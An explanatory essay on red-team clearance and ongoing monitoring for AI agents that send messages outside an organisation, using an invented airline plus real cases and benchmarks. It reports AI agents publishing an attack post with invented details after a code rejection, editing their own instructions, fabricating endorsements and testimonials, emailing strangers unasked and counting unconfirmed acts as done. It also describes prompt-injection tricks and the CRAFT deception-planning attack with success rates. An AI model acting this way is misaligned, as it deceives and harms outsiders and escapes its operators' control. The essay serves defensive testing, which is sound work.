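# Red-team clearance and ongoing monitoring for AI agents that communicate with outsiders

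## What the policy requires

Under red-team clearance with ongoing monitoring, an organisation lets an AI agent send messages to customers or the public without a person approving each one, on two conditions. Before release, testers must attack the agent and a responsible person must record a decision to let it send messages. After release, someone must watch what it sends and be able to stop it.

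### The terms, and an airline

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and takes actions through tools. It can send email or pay a passenger's refund, while a plain chatbot can only explain how to claim one. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document divides such a system into the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, each of which gives an attacker another way in.

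Picture an airline (an invented one) with a support agent that answers 20,000 customer emails a week.

- Inputs: the customer's email, with any attachments and any older messages quoted beneath it; the booking record; the airline's fare and refund rules.
- Tools: a booking lookup that can read records but not change them; a refund tool that pays up to $200 a time; a tool that sends email.
- Recipients: whoever wrote in. Most are passengers. Some are relatives or travel agents, and a few are strangers who claim to be passengers.

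The airline can't control who writes to that inbox. The $200 cap applies to each refund, not to the total. Not every email will draw the maximum refund, but if every email in a week did, the cap would still allow the airline to pay out $4 million.

External communication means any message, post, file or data that an agent sends to someone outside the organisation running it. The airline's replies count. Passenger details would also count if the airline later connected the agent to a partner hotel's reservation system and the agent sent them there. A note to a supervisor inside the company would not count.

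A message is autonomous if the agent sends it without a person approving that particular message first. Convictional's *AI Agent Use Policy* (2025) similarly defines an autonomous action as any change an agent makes to a system without explicit approval for that one action. Neither general permission given in advance nor notice given afterwards counts as approval. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates degrees of autonomy with meeting invitations. At its second level, the software drafts an invitation and a person approves it. At the third, the software schedules the meeting itself under delegated permissions, then notifies the user. Autonomous communication, as defined here, starts at the third level.

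Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a phishing email whose hidden prompt causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Someone attacking the airline might use white type on a white background to tell the agent that a supervisor has already approved a $200 refund.

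OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, classes emails, PDFs, chats and web pages as untrusted content and counts only direct instructions from the user as permission. This rule suits a personal assistant better than the airline's agent. A personal assistant works for its user, and the emails it reads come from other people. At the airline, the untrusted email is also the request that the agent exists to serve. The agent has to act on one part of the email, such as a request for a refund, and give no weight to another, such as a claim that the refund rules don't apply, so a filter that simply discards instructions from outsiders won't work.

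Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules, in order to find faults before release. The airline's red team would try to get the agent to reveal a stranger's itinerary or refund a flight nobody booked. Functional testing, by contrast, checks that the agent does its intended job on expected inputs. Red teams usually combine human testers with software that generates attacks in bulk. Salesforce's *Promote responsible and ethical agents* describes automated testing as an addition to human-driven testing, not a replacement for it.

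Clearance is a recorded decision that a specified version of an agent may communicate externally, within stated limits, after red-teaming. It is easy to confuse with the test report, and Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, argues for keeping them apart. A red-team report can reveal unsafe behaviour, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the organisation can enforce its decision. Bousetouane would also have the organisation settle who owns the agent, who approved it, what it may do and when it needs reassessment. (Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose testing software the paper describes, so some enthusiasm for formal release reviews is to be expected. The distinction holds up without the software.)

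Monitoring means recording what a released agent does, checking those records, and making someone responsible for acting on the findings. The strongest action that person can take is to suspend the agent, so that it cannot send external messages until the organisation has repaired it and cleared it again.

### Three arrangements

Organisations that connect an agent to an outgoing mailbox can supervise it in roughly three ways.

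Under **per-message approval**, the agent drafts each message and a person sends it. Convictional forbids its staff to let agents communicate with customers unless a person reviews each action. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask its user immediately before it sends or posts anything or otherwise represents the user to a third party. The Government of Canada wants a review step before an agent sends or publishes anything, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. That exception doesn't cover an email to a customer, because nobody can reliably unsend it.

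Having a person approve every message is, in theory, the most cautious arrangement, and it is probably the right one for an agent that writes ten messages a day. At the airline, spending one minute on each email would take about 333 hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff. Reviewers would also get tired, and a reviewer who has already approved 400 good drafts that day may not read the next one carefully. The Government of Canada tells departments to plan for reviewer fatigue, and warns that people under workload pressure begin to treat an AI system's recommendations as decisions.

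Under **one-time clearance**, the organisation attacks the agent before launch, fixes what it finds, and then lets the agent send messages freely. This removes the staffing cost, but the agent running in autumn may differ from the one tested in spring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a red-team evaluation that passes at deployment may fail after a model upgrade. New tools or rewritten prompts can have the same effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends replaying past incidents and red-team attacks after every change to the model, the memory policy or the software around the tools. At the airline, the change could be as routine as the model's supplier retiring the old version, or someone in marketing adding a paragraph about a summer promotion to the agent's instructions.

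Even an agent that never changes can have a fault that its test missed. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 5,000, both in testing and in real use. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss it about 82% of the time. In real use, the airline's agent would show the fault about four times a week.

The policy requires the organisation to test the agent by attacking it, clear a particular version for use within limits, and monitor what it does for as long as it can send messages. Monitoring continues even if the agent behaves well. The Government of Canada accepts that consistent performance may lower the remaining risk, but still calls for monitoring, especially as conditions change.

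Without per-message approval, a monitor usually sees a bad message after the customer has received it, so monitoring can stop the fiftieth wrongful refund much more easily than the first. Any harm that a single email can do, such as by revealing a passenger's itinerary to a violent ex-partner, therefore has to be guarded against before the agent is released, through the red-team test and hard limits on what the agent can reach.

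Some authorities would allow the airline's agent to do less. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend both red-teaming and continuous monitoring, but they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one of their cautionary scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An airline that followed this advice strictly might clear the agent to answer baggage questions but leave the refund tool switched off.

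### What "standing" adds

A standing policy requires a red-team test for every agent by default, and anyone who wants to skip the test has to make the case for an exemption. Without such a policy, someone has to argue for a test each time a team wants to launch. This is typically someone from security, arguing late in the project after management has already announced a launch date, and the argument sometimes fails.

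The default matters most for agents that nobody thinks of as risky. The airline would not forget to test its refund agent, but it is more likely to miss a small agent that a regional office built to send gate-change notices. Under a standing policy, that agent cannot send messages until it has been cleared. Organisations can still match the depth of the test to the risk, and most would have to.

### Microsoft's requirement for new agents

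Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* is the closest public text to such a policy. It is guidance for organisations that build agents on the company's Azure AI Foundry platform. Microsoft recommends a requirement because some teams skip red-teaming when it is optional.

Microsoft asks the organisation to define in advance which attack scenarios testers must run against each new agent, how severe a finding must be to count as a failure, and who reviews the results. The organisation should also match the intensity of the test to the risk. In Microsoft's example, an internal agent that answers common questions from a fixed set of documents needs only a baseline scan, unlike a customer-facing agent that can trigger financial transactions. The airline's agent belongs in the second category.

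Before an agent moves from staging (the test environment) to production, its developers submit the scan results to a security review team. If the scan found a vulnerability above the severity threshold, the organisation blocks the release until the developers fix it and rescan. Administrators can also see on a central dashboard which agents have not passed the required scans, so enforcement doesn't depend on each team reporting honestly on its own work.

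The scan comes from Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent. According to Microsoft (2025), it tests an agent with simulated attacks based on the organisation's own risk definitions and policies and on the tools the agent can use. Two principles of Zero Trust, a security approach in which no user or system is trusted by default, explain the gate as Microsoft applies them to AI. "Verify explicitly" means here that approval depends on test results rather than on design documents or a developer's assurances. "Assume breach" means designing on the expectation that attacks such as prompt injection will sometimes succeed.

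Microsoft rates the effort of setting up this requirement as low, but that rating covers only writing the rule, for a customer who already has the scanning tool. It does not include fixing the problems the scan finds, which is probably more work.

The requirement differs from the policy described here in two ways. It covers all new agents, including those that never write to anyone outside, and it applies only until release. Microsoft's general Zero Trust principles include continuous evaluation of agents' behaviour, but this evaluation is not a condition of the approval.

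### No published rule for outside messages

No company or AI laboratory appears to have published a rule that requires both red-team clearance and monitoring specifically for messages to outsiders, but several have published parts of one.

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* comes close to this policy on monitoring. The university puts "external-facing" agents in a separate category and requires telling correspondents that they are dealing with AI, filtering what the agent writes, monitoring it continuously, and naming a person on call for incidents. It does not require a red-team test, and its best-practice list calls for human approval of external communications, which again means approving each message.

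The closest existing practice for testing comes from Parloa, which makes customer-service agents. In *Red teaming conversational AI agents*, Deutsch (2026) describes a typical exercise of 1,000 to 1,500 or more adversarial conversations, which ends in one of three recommendations: approved for deployment, approved with conditions, or not approved. After the customer applies fixes, Parloa runs the same attacks again. However, this is a vendor's account of its own service, and the company deploying the agent can ignore the recommendation unless its own policy makes it binding.

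AI laboratories apply similar checks to the underlying models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company made internal use of the model conditional on an alignment evaluation, and that it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools. These checks are useful to the airline as a customer, but they can't show whether an agent built on the model will honour the airline's refund rules, because OpenAI has never seen those rules.

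So an organisation that wants the policy has to write it for itself, with some help from official guidance and certification schemes.

### The steps in order

For the airline, the policy would run like this:

1. The airline lists every agent that can send anything outside the company. New agents start with sending switched off.
2. It names an owner for each agent and writes down the rules the agent must never break, such as "no booking details to anyone who has not proved who they are".
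3. Testers attack the exact version that the airline intends to release. They record the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the agent break a stated rule.
4. Developers repair the faults, and the testers rerun the attacks.
5. A named reviewer from outside the development team grants, limits or refuses clearance, and records the version, the limits and the reasons.
6. The agent begins to send within those limits, and monitoring starts with the first message.
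7. If monitoring turns up a serious breach, the person on duty suspends the agent. It stays suspended until developers have repaired it and the reviewer has cleared it again.
8. When anyone changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the refund cap, the airline goes back to step 3 before the changed agent writes to a customer.

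## Why messages to outsiders get a stricter rule

The airline's policy delays launches and takes up testers' time, but only for agents that write to people outside the company. These messages get a stricter rule for four reasons. Nobody can reliably recall them, readers and courts tend to treat them as the organisation's own words, one fault can repeat across thousands of them, and strangers can often choose what the agent reads before it writes. Not all four reasons apply to every agent that sends such messages, and some also apply to agents that never send any.

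### A sent message stays sent

If an internal agent puts a wrong note on a booking, a supervisor can often correct it before anyone relies on it. Once an email reaches a passenger, the airline no longer controls the copies. How much this matters depends on the message. The airline can correct a wrong baggage allowance with a second email, which most passengers will see before they pack, but it can't undo the disclosure if it sends an itinerary to the wrong person.

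A web page is easier to undo only if its owner is willing to delete it, and in February 2026 one owner left a page up. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that the project accepts new code only if a person who understands it is involved. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement anyway, and Shambaugh closed the request.

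The agent looked up Shambaugh's record and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing the maintainer of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It invented some of the details. It then posted a link to the attack under the closed request, with the advice "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly from people who had followed a direct link to its blog. Deleting the page would not have undone its effect on those readers.

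The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an AI agent on their own machines. Its operator later came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh (2026) reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent would fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement also says "I did tell it what to say", but given the rest, this is probably a slip for "did not". After complaints arrived, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

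Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. He found that the attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, which gives the first explanation some support. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that an owner could easily have prompted it. If the owner did, the case is mostly about a malicious person using an agent as a tool.

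If the agent did act alone, functional testing would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agent could find a bug and submit a fix, which was its job. A red team would have had a better chance, since rejecting the agent's code is an obvious test. But nobody knows whether the agent would attack after one rejection in three or one in three hundred, and a short test would probably miss the attack if it were as rare as the second.

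The agent could also edit the file that defined its personality, which contained lines such as "Don't stand down". The operator did not know when that line was added. Under the airline's policy, an agent would lose its clearance the first time it rewrote its own instructions.

Monitoring after publication could not have prevented the attack, but it could have shortened the six days. The operator already knew about the complaints and didn't stop the agent. A ban on unsolicited messages would have worked only if it had covered code submissions as well as email, because without the submission there would have been no rejection to write about.

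An internal agent may also do irreversible harm, for example by deleting booking records. With an internal message, though, the organisation usually knows who received it and can reach them.

### The organisation answers for the words

Someone who gets an answer from an airline will usually take it to be the airline's answer, whoever or whatever wrote it. The best-known legal test of that assumption is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same site with the correct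 rule, which excluded claims after travel.

Moffatt booked flights in both directions and applied for the refund within a week. The airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on that website, and that customers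 had no reason to check one part against another. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt reasonable care and had not taken it. He awarded C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees.

The ordinary functional test would have been enough here. Bereavement fares are a routine subject, and a tester with the airline's own web page open could have found the error with one question. A red team might also have found it, or might have missed it by spending the week trying to extract other people's bookings. Monitoring could have prevented Moffatt's loss only if someone had noticed the same answer going to an earlier customer. A ban on unsolicited messages would not have prevented the loss, because Moffatt had asked about the fares.

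The decision is weaker support for a policy on AI agents than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, and nothing in the decision suggests that it could issue a refund. However, the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology behind the chatbot.

German courts have since gone further. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. A user had asked the company's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and in later answers gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. The company said a contractor had built the chatbot, its source texts contained no such claims, and the chatbot composed its answers autonomously.

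The court treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct. It found that the company controlled the chatbot, since after the complaint it had stopped the false claims quite easily with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court also did not accept that customers know to check what chatbots tell them. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes. It barred the company from repeating the claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

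In the Hamm judgment, the court added that, even on the company's own view of the law, it should have checked before launch that the chatbot would answer such an obvious question correctly, which is a functional test. The court expressly left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question, which is closer to what a red team does. The judgment therefore gives a company good reason to test ordinary questions, but rather less reason to think it will be liable for whatever a manipulative stranger gets the chatbot to say.

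Later that month, a Munich court similarly held that the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results are Google's own content and that the company is directly liable for them (LG München I, 2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and Hamm decisions may be signs of a trend in which courts effectively hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, however careful the companies were. That fits Hamm better than *Moffatt*, which depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care. A record of its tests would at least have given the airline some evidence to show the tribunal. DLA Piper had found no comparable decision in the United States by June 2026, although California has limited the "AI did it" defence by statute.

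A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion in a case described by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. An AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, then promised ¥100,000 if the answer proved false and suggested suing. The user sued, and in January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, holding that the promise did not bind the provider. The court also found that the developer had never authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf, according to the Chinese news outlet Sixth Tone. The invented airline would struggle to use that argument, because it gave its agent a refund tool and told it to answer customers about refunds.

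Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *AI and Liability* that companies should be liable for what their AI agents say, even if this makes some uses unprofitable. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *AI and Liability*, they warn that exempting companies from this liability would reward them for replacing human writers, lawyers or doctors with AI that makes the same mistakes. This seems right, and it also applies to an airline's support desk.

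The legal reason for strictness is weaker inside a company, because an employee misled by an internal agent is more likely to complain to the IT desk than to a tribunal. But it applies again if the employee copies the wrong answer into a letter to a customer.

### One fault repeats

The sum in *Moffatt* was small because one passenger sued over one mistake. Suppose one in 500 of the invented airline's emails asks about bereavement fares, or 40 a week. If the agent gave the same false answer each time, and each passenger lost what Moffatt lost, the cost would be about C$26,000 a week. Fifty human staff would also make mistakes, but usually not the same one all week unless they had a bad script.

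AI Village shows how such an error can spread. The project, run by the non-profit Sage, gives several AI agents their own computers and email accounts and a shared group chat, then sets them goals in public. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that during two weeks of 2025 the project's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

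Some of the emails promoted a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and turned both down. One agent then told the others that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool, and they began to cite this as an endorsement. Over dozens of emails, the agents exaggerated the claim until they were saying the charity was deploying the tool worldwide. One agent repeated the endorsement even though its own memory file recorded the rejection.

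In a second campaign, for a word game, the agents made up teachers who used the game and testimonials from them. This time their emails were mostly accurate at first, and the inventions started after about five to ten emails. A functional test that checked only the first five could therefore have passed an agent whose later emails were full of inventions. A longer test would probably have caught the problem without any attack. Not every agent did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails in the same project, and AI Village found them truthful.

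Internal agents repeat their faults too. An internal agent that misreads a fare rule could spoil thousands of bookings without writing to anyone. The Heifer error began as a message between agents and reached outsiders only because some of the agents could send email. But colleagues can compare the answers they get, while passengers who get the same wrong answer usually don't know each other. When an agent repeats a fault, though, one repair can correct every later message.

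### Writing to people who never asked

After AI Village published its findings about the false emails in November 2025, its agents kept their email accounts. Their new goal for Christmas week was to do "random acts of kindness". According to the project's own log, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, but the agents mostly counted the emails they sent. The log's summary, which an AI model wrote and which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, lists 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed positive response.

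One of the recipients was Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's records. Claude Opus 4.5 got Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email. It wrote six paragraphs thanking Pike for his work, then confirmed delivery by checking that its Sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages. Pike responded with a furious public post. Dan Abramov, another developer on the list, told the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'", and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop."

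Willison thinks it is wrong to let agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review, however accurate the message. A person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He thinks AI Village missed this point about the earlier campaigns by concentrating on errors. Pike was not complaining about mistakes in the email's account of his career, either.

On this view a better agent doesn't solve the problem. A red team can only test an agent against the rules it has, and AI Village had no rule against writing to strangers until the complaints arrived. A functional test might have revealed the missing confirmations, but the email to Pike would have passed, because it was well written and reached the right person. Monitoring had already revealed problems in November, and acting on them would have prevented the email. A ban on unsolicited messages would have prevented it directly.

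AI Village introduced that ban after the complaints. In a reply that Willison reproduces, its co-creator Adam Binksmith said the team had changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email, and probably should have done so when the agents began emailing charities. The log records a further instruction the same week not to submit or comment on code at GitHub, where the matplotlib dispute began two months later.

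Both bans were only instructions. Willison at first thought it would be better to disable the email accounts, then realised that agents with free use of a computer could open new ones elsewhere. The invented airline is better placed because its agent has only three tools, and the airline can set the email tool to answer only people who have written in.

Some people welcome such messages. *An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes an agent that had found Danjou's blog posts, connected them to a product idea and written with something relevant, which was "more than most human readers do". Binksmith thought the time wasted by the Christmas emails would be "pretty minimal", which is true for one email. But if each of 20,000 unwanted emails takes ten seconds to read and delete, together they use up about 56 hours of other people's time, and the sender bears none of that loss.

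In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) reported a sharp rise in promotional emails that AI had apparently customised for each recipient. Sloan finds them worse than ordinary mass mailings because they are "fundamentally dishonest" about the sender's interest. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, shows that autonomous agents were also writing to him by September.

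Willison's objection stands because one pleased recipient doesn't give an organisation permission to write to everybody else. Red-team clearance can't resolve it, so the policy needs a separate rule about whom an agent may contact. For the airline, that rule would allow replies to people who write in and gate-change notices to people with bookings, but it would bar the support agent from sending holiday offers to strangers.

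### Strangers choose what the agent reads

Nobody in these three cases set out to attack an agent. Moffatt asked a plain question, Shambaugh turned down some code, and Pike did nothing. The cases show that agents and chatbots can harm outsiders in ordinary use. They support functional testing, monitoring and limits on contact at least as well as they support red-teaming. The specific argument for red-teaming is that an outsider may be hostile, and evidence for that has to come from real attacks or tests that imitate them.

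*Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) explains why an email agent is an attractive target, using Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside. In Willison's example, a stranger writes to someone's email assistant, claims to have the owner's permission, and asks it to forward any password-reset emails and then delete them. The airline's agent has all three elements because it reads strangers' emails, can look up bookings and can send replies.

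Taking away any one of them makes the agent safer. Fowler describes someone who gives an agent read-only access to email and no internet connection. The agent writes its drafts to a plain text file, so that nothing can be hidden in the formatting, and a person reviews them. Fowler admits that such an agent is far less capable, and for the airline this would mean going back to per-message approval.

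As of February 2026, Fowler had heard of no major security disaster caused by agents handling email, but took little comfort from that because attackers might not have tried yet.

This reason depends on what an agent reads, so it doesn't fully match the policy's boundary. The agent that sends gate-change notices works from the airline's own flight data, and strangers have almost no influence over it beyond what they type into the name field of a booking. But an internal agent that summarises complaints reads the same hostile emails as the support agent. It can't send a stranger's itinerary to an attacker, but it could still mislead staff or, with the right tools, alter a booking. An airline that red-teams only the agents that message outsiders will leave this internal agent untested.

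### Harmless messages and the cost of delay

Nearly all of the airline's emails would probably be harmless even without testing the agent, because most passengers want to know about baggage or seats. Each week that clearance takes, 20,000 passengers wait longer for an answer, or the airline pays people to write the replies. A passenger arranging a funeral may need to know the fare today. Delay harms customers too, but those harms are less likely to reach the news or a tribunal.

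Even if 99.9% of the emails are harmless, the other 0.1% come to 20 a week. If each leads to a wrongful refund of $200, the airline loses $4,000 a week, and a $40,000 test that led to a repair would pay for itself in ten weeks. The test may not find the fault, however, and this estimate leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as a disclosed itinerary.

The airline can also avoid much of the delay. While the red team works, the airline can use per-message approval, which is usually still faster than writing each reply from scratch. It could also clear the agent for baggage questions first.

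The objection is right for some agents. If the gate-change agent fills in a fixed template from the airline's own data and writes only to passengers on the flight, a month of adversarial testing would be a waste. An afternoon spent checking the template, the recipient list and the name field should be enough.

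## How adversarial clearance differs from functional testing

Suppose the airline runs a functional test of its support agent, using 500 old customer emails for which it knows the correct replies, and the agent handles 490 correctly. That 98% is a fair estimate of how the agent will do next month, as long as next month's emails are similar to the old ones.

A red team would have little use for most of those emails. It might take one refund request that the agent correctly refused, add a forged note from a supervisor, and keep rewriting the note until the agent paid. Knowing the 98% figure would barely help anyone predict how many rewrites that would take.

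| | Functional testing | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does the agent do its job on the emails we expect? | What is the worst thing an opponent can make the agent do? |
| Who picks the inputs | The airline, in advance | An opponent, who reads each reply before writing the next email |
| What counts as a pass | The right answer and the right action | No broken rule, with honest requests still handled |
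| Summary | Average success rate, and success on every repeat | Attack success rate for each kind of attack, and the worst single result |
| Goes out of date when | The airline's rules, software or customers change | Any of those change, or attackers find a new method |

Functional and adversarial tests should both include forbidden requests. Honest passengers often ask for refunds that the rules don't allow, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that τ²-bench, a standard functional test, includes tasks that the agent must refuse. These passengers accept the refusal, or at least don't forge anything to get around it.

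An agent shouldn't pass either test by refusing everything. One that refused every refund would defeat every attack on the refund tool but be useless to the airline. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), which tests banking agents against fraudulent callers, requires more than refusal. The agent must recognise the warning sign, and if it passes the caller to a human colleague, it must give the correct reason, because a wrong one could mislead the colleague.

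### τ-bench, a functional test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used functional test for customer-service agents. It uses two imaginary businesses, an airline and a shop. The airline has a written policy, tools for looking up, booking, changing and cancelling flights, and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

A second language model plays the customer in each of 50 airline tasks. It follows a private script that gives it an identity, a goal and some preferences. It sees what the agent writes but not which tools the agent uses. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

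A program scores each test. Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that only one final database state is correct. The agent passes if it leaves the database in that state and its messages include the facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund.

An average success rate doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same request, so they also introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k repeated attempts at a task succeed. If testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

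C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The testers then average this over all tasks. For example, if the agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, there are 70 ways to pick four of the runs, and 15 of them contain only successes. Its pass^4 on that task is 15/70, or 21%, although it succeeds 75% of the time.

The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's on an average attempt. Its pass^8 for the shop was below 25%. If every shop task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The real figure was much higher because GPT-4o completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. This makes the agent easier to repair, since a fault that always appears on one kind of request is easier to find than an intermittent one.

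Sierra, the customer-service AI company where τ-bench began, reports in *τ-knowledge* that by 2026 leading models routinely completed more than 80% of the older tasks. The company has since added much harder tasks, set in a fictional bank with 698 internal documents. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of them on an average attempt, and its pass^4 was 20.6%. Agents are also inconsistent outside customer service. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step work in real software products, Kimi-K3 completed 88% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 59% all three times.

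The invented airline can't infer its own error rate from these τ-bench scores, because most of its passengers ask about baggage or seats, which is easier than most of what τ-bench contains. To measure that rate, it needs to test the agent on its own emails and fare rules.

Adversarial clearance should also check how the agent reached each answer, because an agent can break a required procedure and still score well on the final result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined conversations with perfect scores on τ²-bench and found agents doing arithmetic in their own text when the rules required a calculator tool. If the arithmetic is correct, nothing in the database shows the violation.

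*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a case in which a program meant to check an agent's actions accepted the agent's claim that a customer's gift card would cover a fare difference. The booking system rejected the card, so the database stayed correct and the agent received a full score. With a more permissive booking system, the same conversation would have been a failure.

The simulated customers are a further weakness. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias" that makes language models playing customers more cooperative than real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also describes simulated users as unreliable stand-ins for human ones. For an airline, a year of real customer complaints is better test material.

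### CRAFT, the same agents with dishonest customers

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, turned τ-bench into a red-team test. To find tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, they ran an agent told to grant every request, compared its actions with the correct ones, and checked the differences by hand. This gave them 20 of the 50 airline tasks. For the retail tasks, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, and built 30 tasks around it.

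Their attack system, CRAFT, divides the work among four components, each run by a language model:

- The policy analyser reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that stand in the customer's way.
- The deception planner invents a false story to get around those rules.
- The avoidance adviser lists true facts that the customer should keep quiet about.
- The dialogue executor talks to the agent and adjusts to its replies.

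A customer who wants to cancel an ineligible ticket might claim to have bought insurance and cite a medical reason, without mentioning that the ticket is basic economy.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. If the agent tried to cancel a flight but got the booking number wrong, it had failed at its job, and the attack had also failed.

Nakash and colleagues compared CRAFT with a customer who simply asks for the forbidden action, and with four general-purpose attacks. These are the results for the airline tasks, with GPT-4o as both attacker and agent and four attempts at each task:

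| Attack | Success rate on one attempt | Tasks with a success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Ordering the agent to ignore its instructions | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Repeating the request | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Simply asking | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak prompt | 35.0% | 50.0% |

The row for simply asking may be the most useful. GPT-4o broke the airline's policy in 42.5% of conversations with a customer who used no tricks, and a functional test with the same 20 requests would have found this without a red team. The famous jailbreak caused fewer violations than simply asking, perhaps because it made the agent more cautious. A red team that relied on such prompts would have made the agent look safer than it was with ordinary customers.

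CRAFT's advantage came mostly from planning. Its success rate fell from 70% to 47% without the component that invents the story, and to 55% without the one that reads the policy. The fictional airline publishes its fare rules, so it should assume that attackers have read them.

The other four models were also vulnerable. With GPT-4o as the attacker, a single CRAFT attempt succeeded 54% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, 68% against Llama 3.3, 71% against GPT-4o mini and 80% against Qwen2.5 70B. Simply asking DeepSeek-V3 once worked almost as often (53%), but within four attempts CRAFT succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 70% for simply asking.

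The shop's authentication rule was much harder to break than the airline's cancellation rule. A single CRAFT attempt succeeded 2.5% of the time against GPT-4o, but 32% of the time against Qwen2.5 70B. Checking who someone is before acting is simpler than working out which tickets qualify for cancellation. An attack success rate therefore depends on the rules as much as on the model, so the airline shouldn't rely on a rate measured for a shop.

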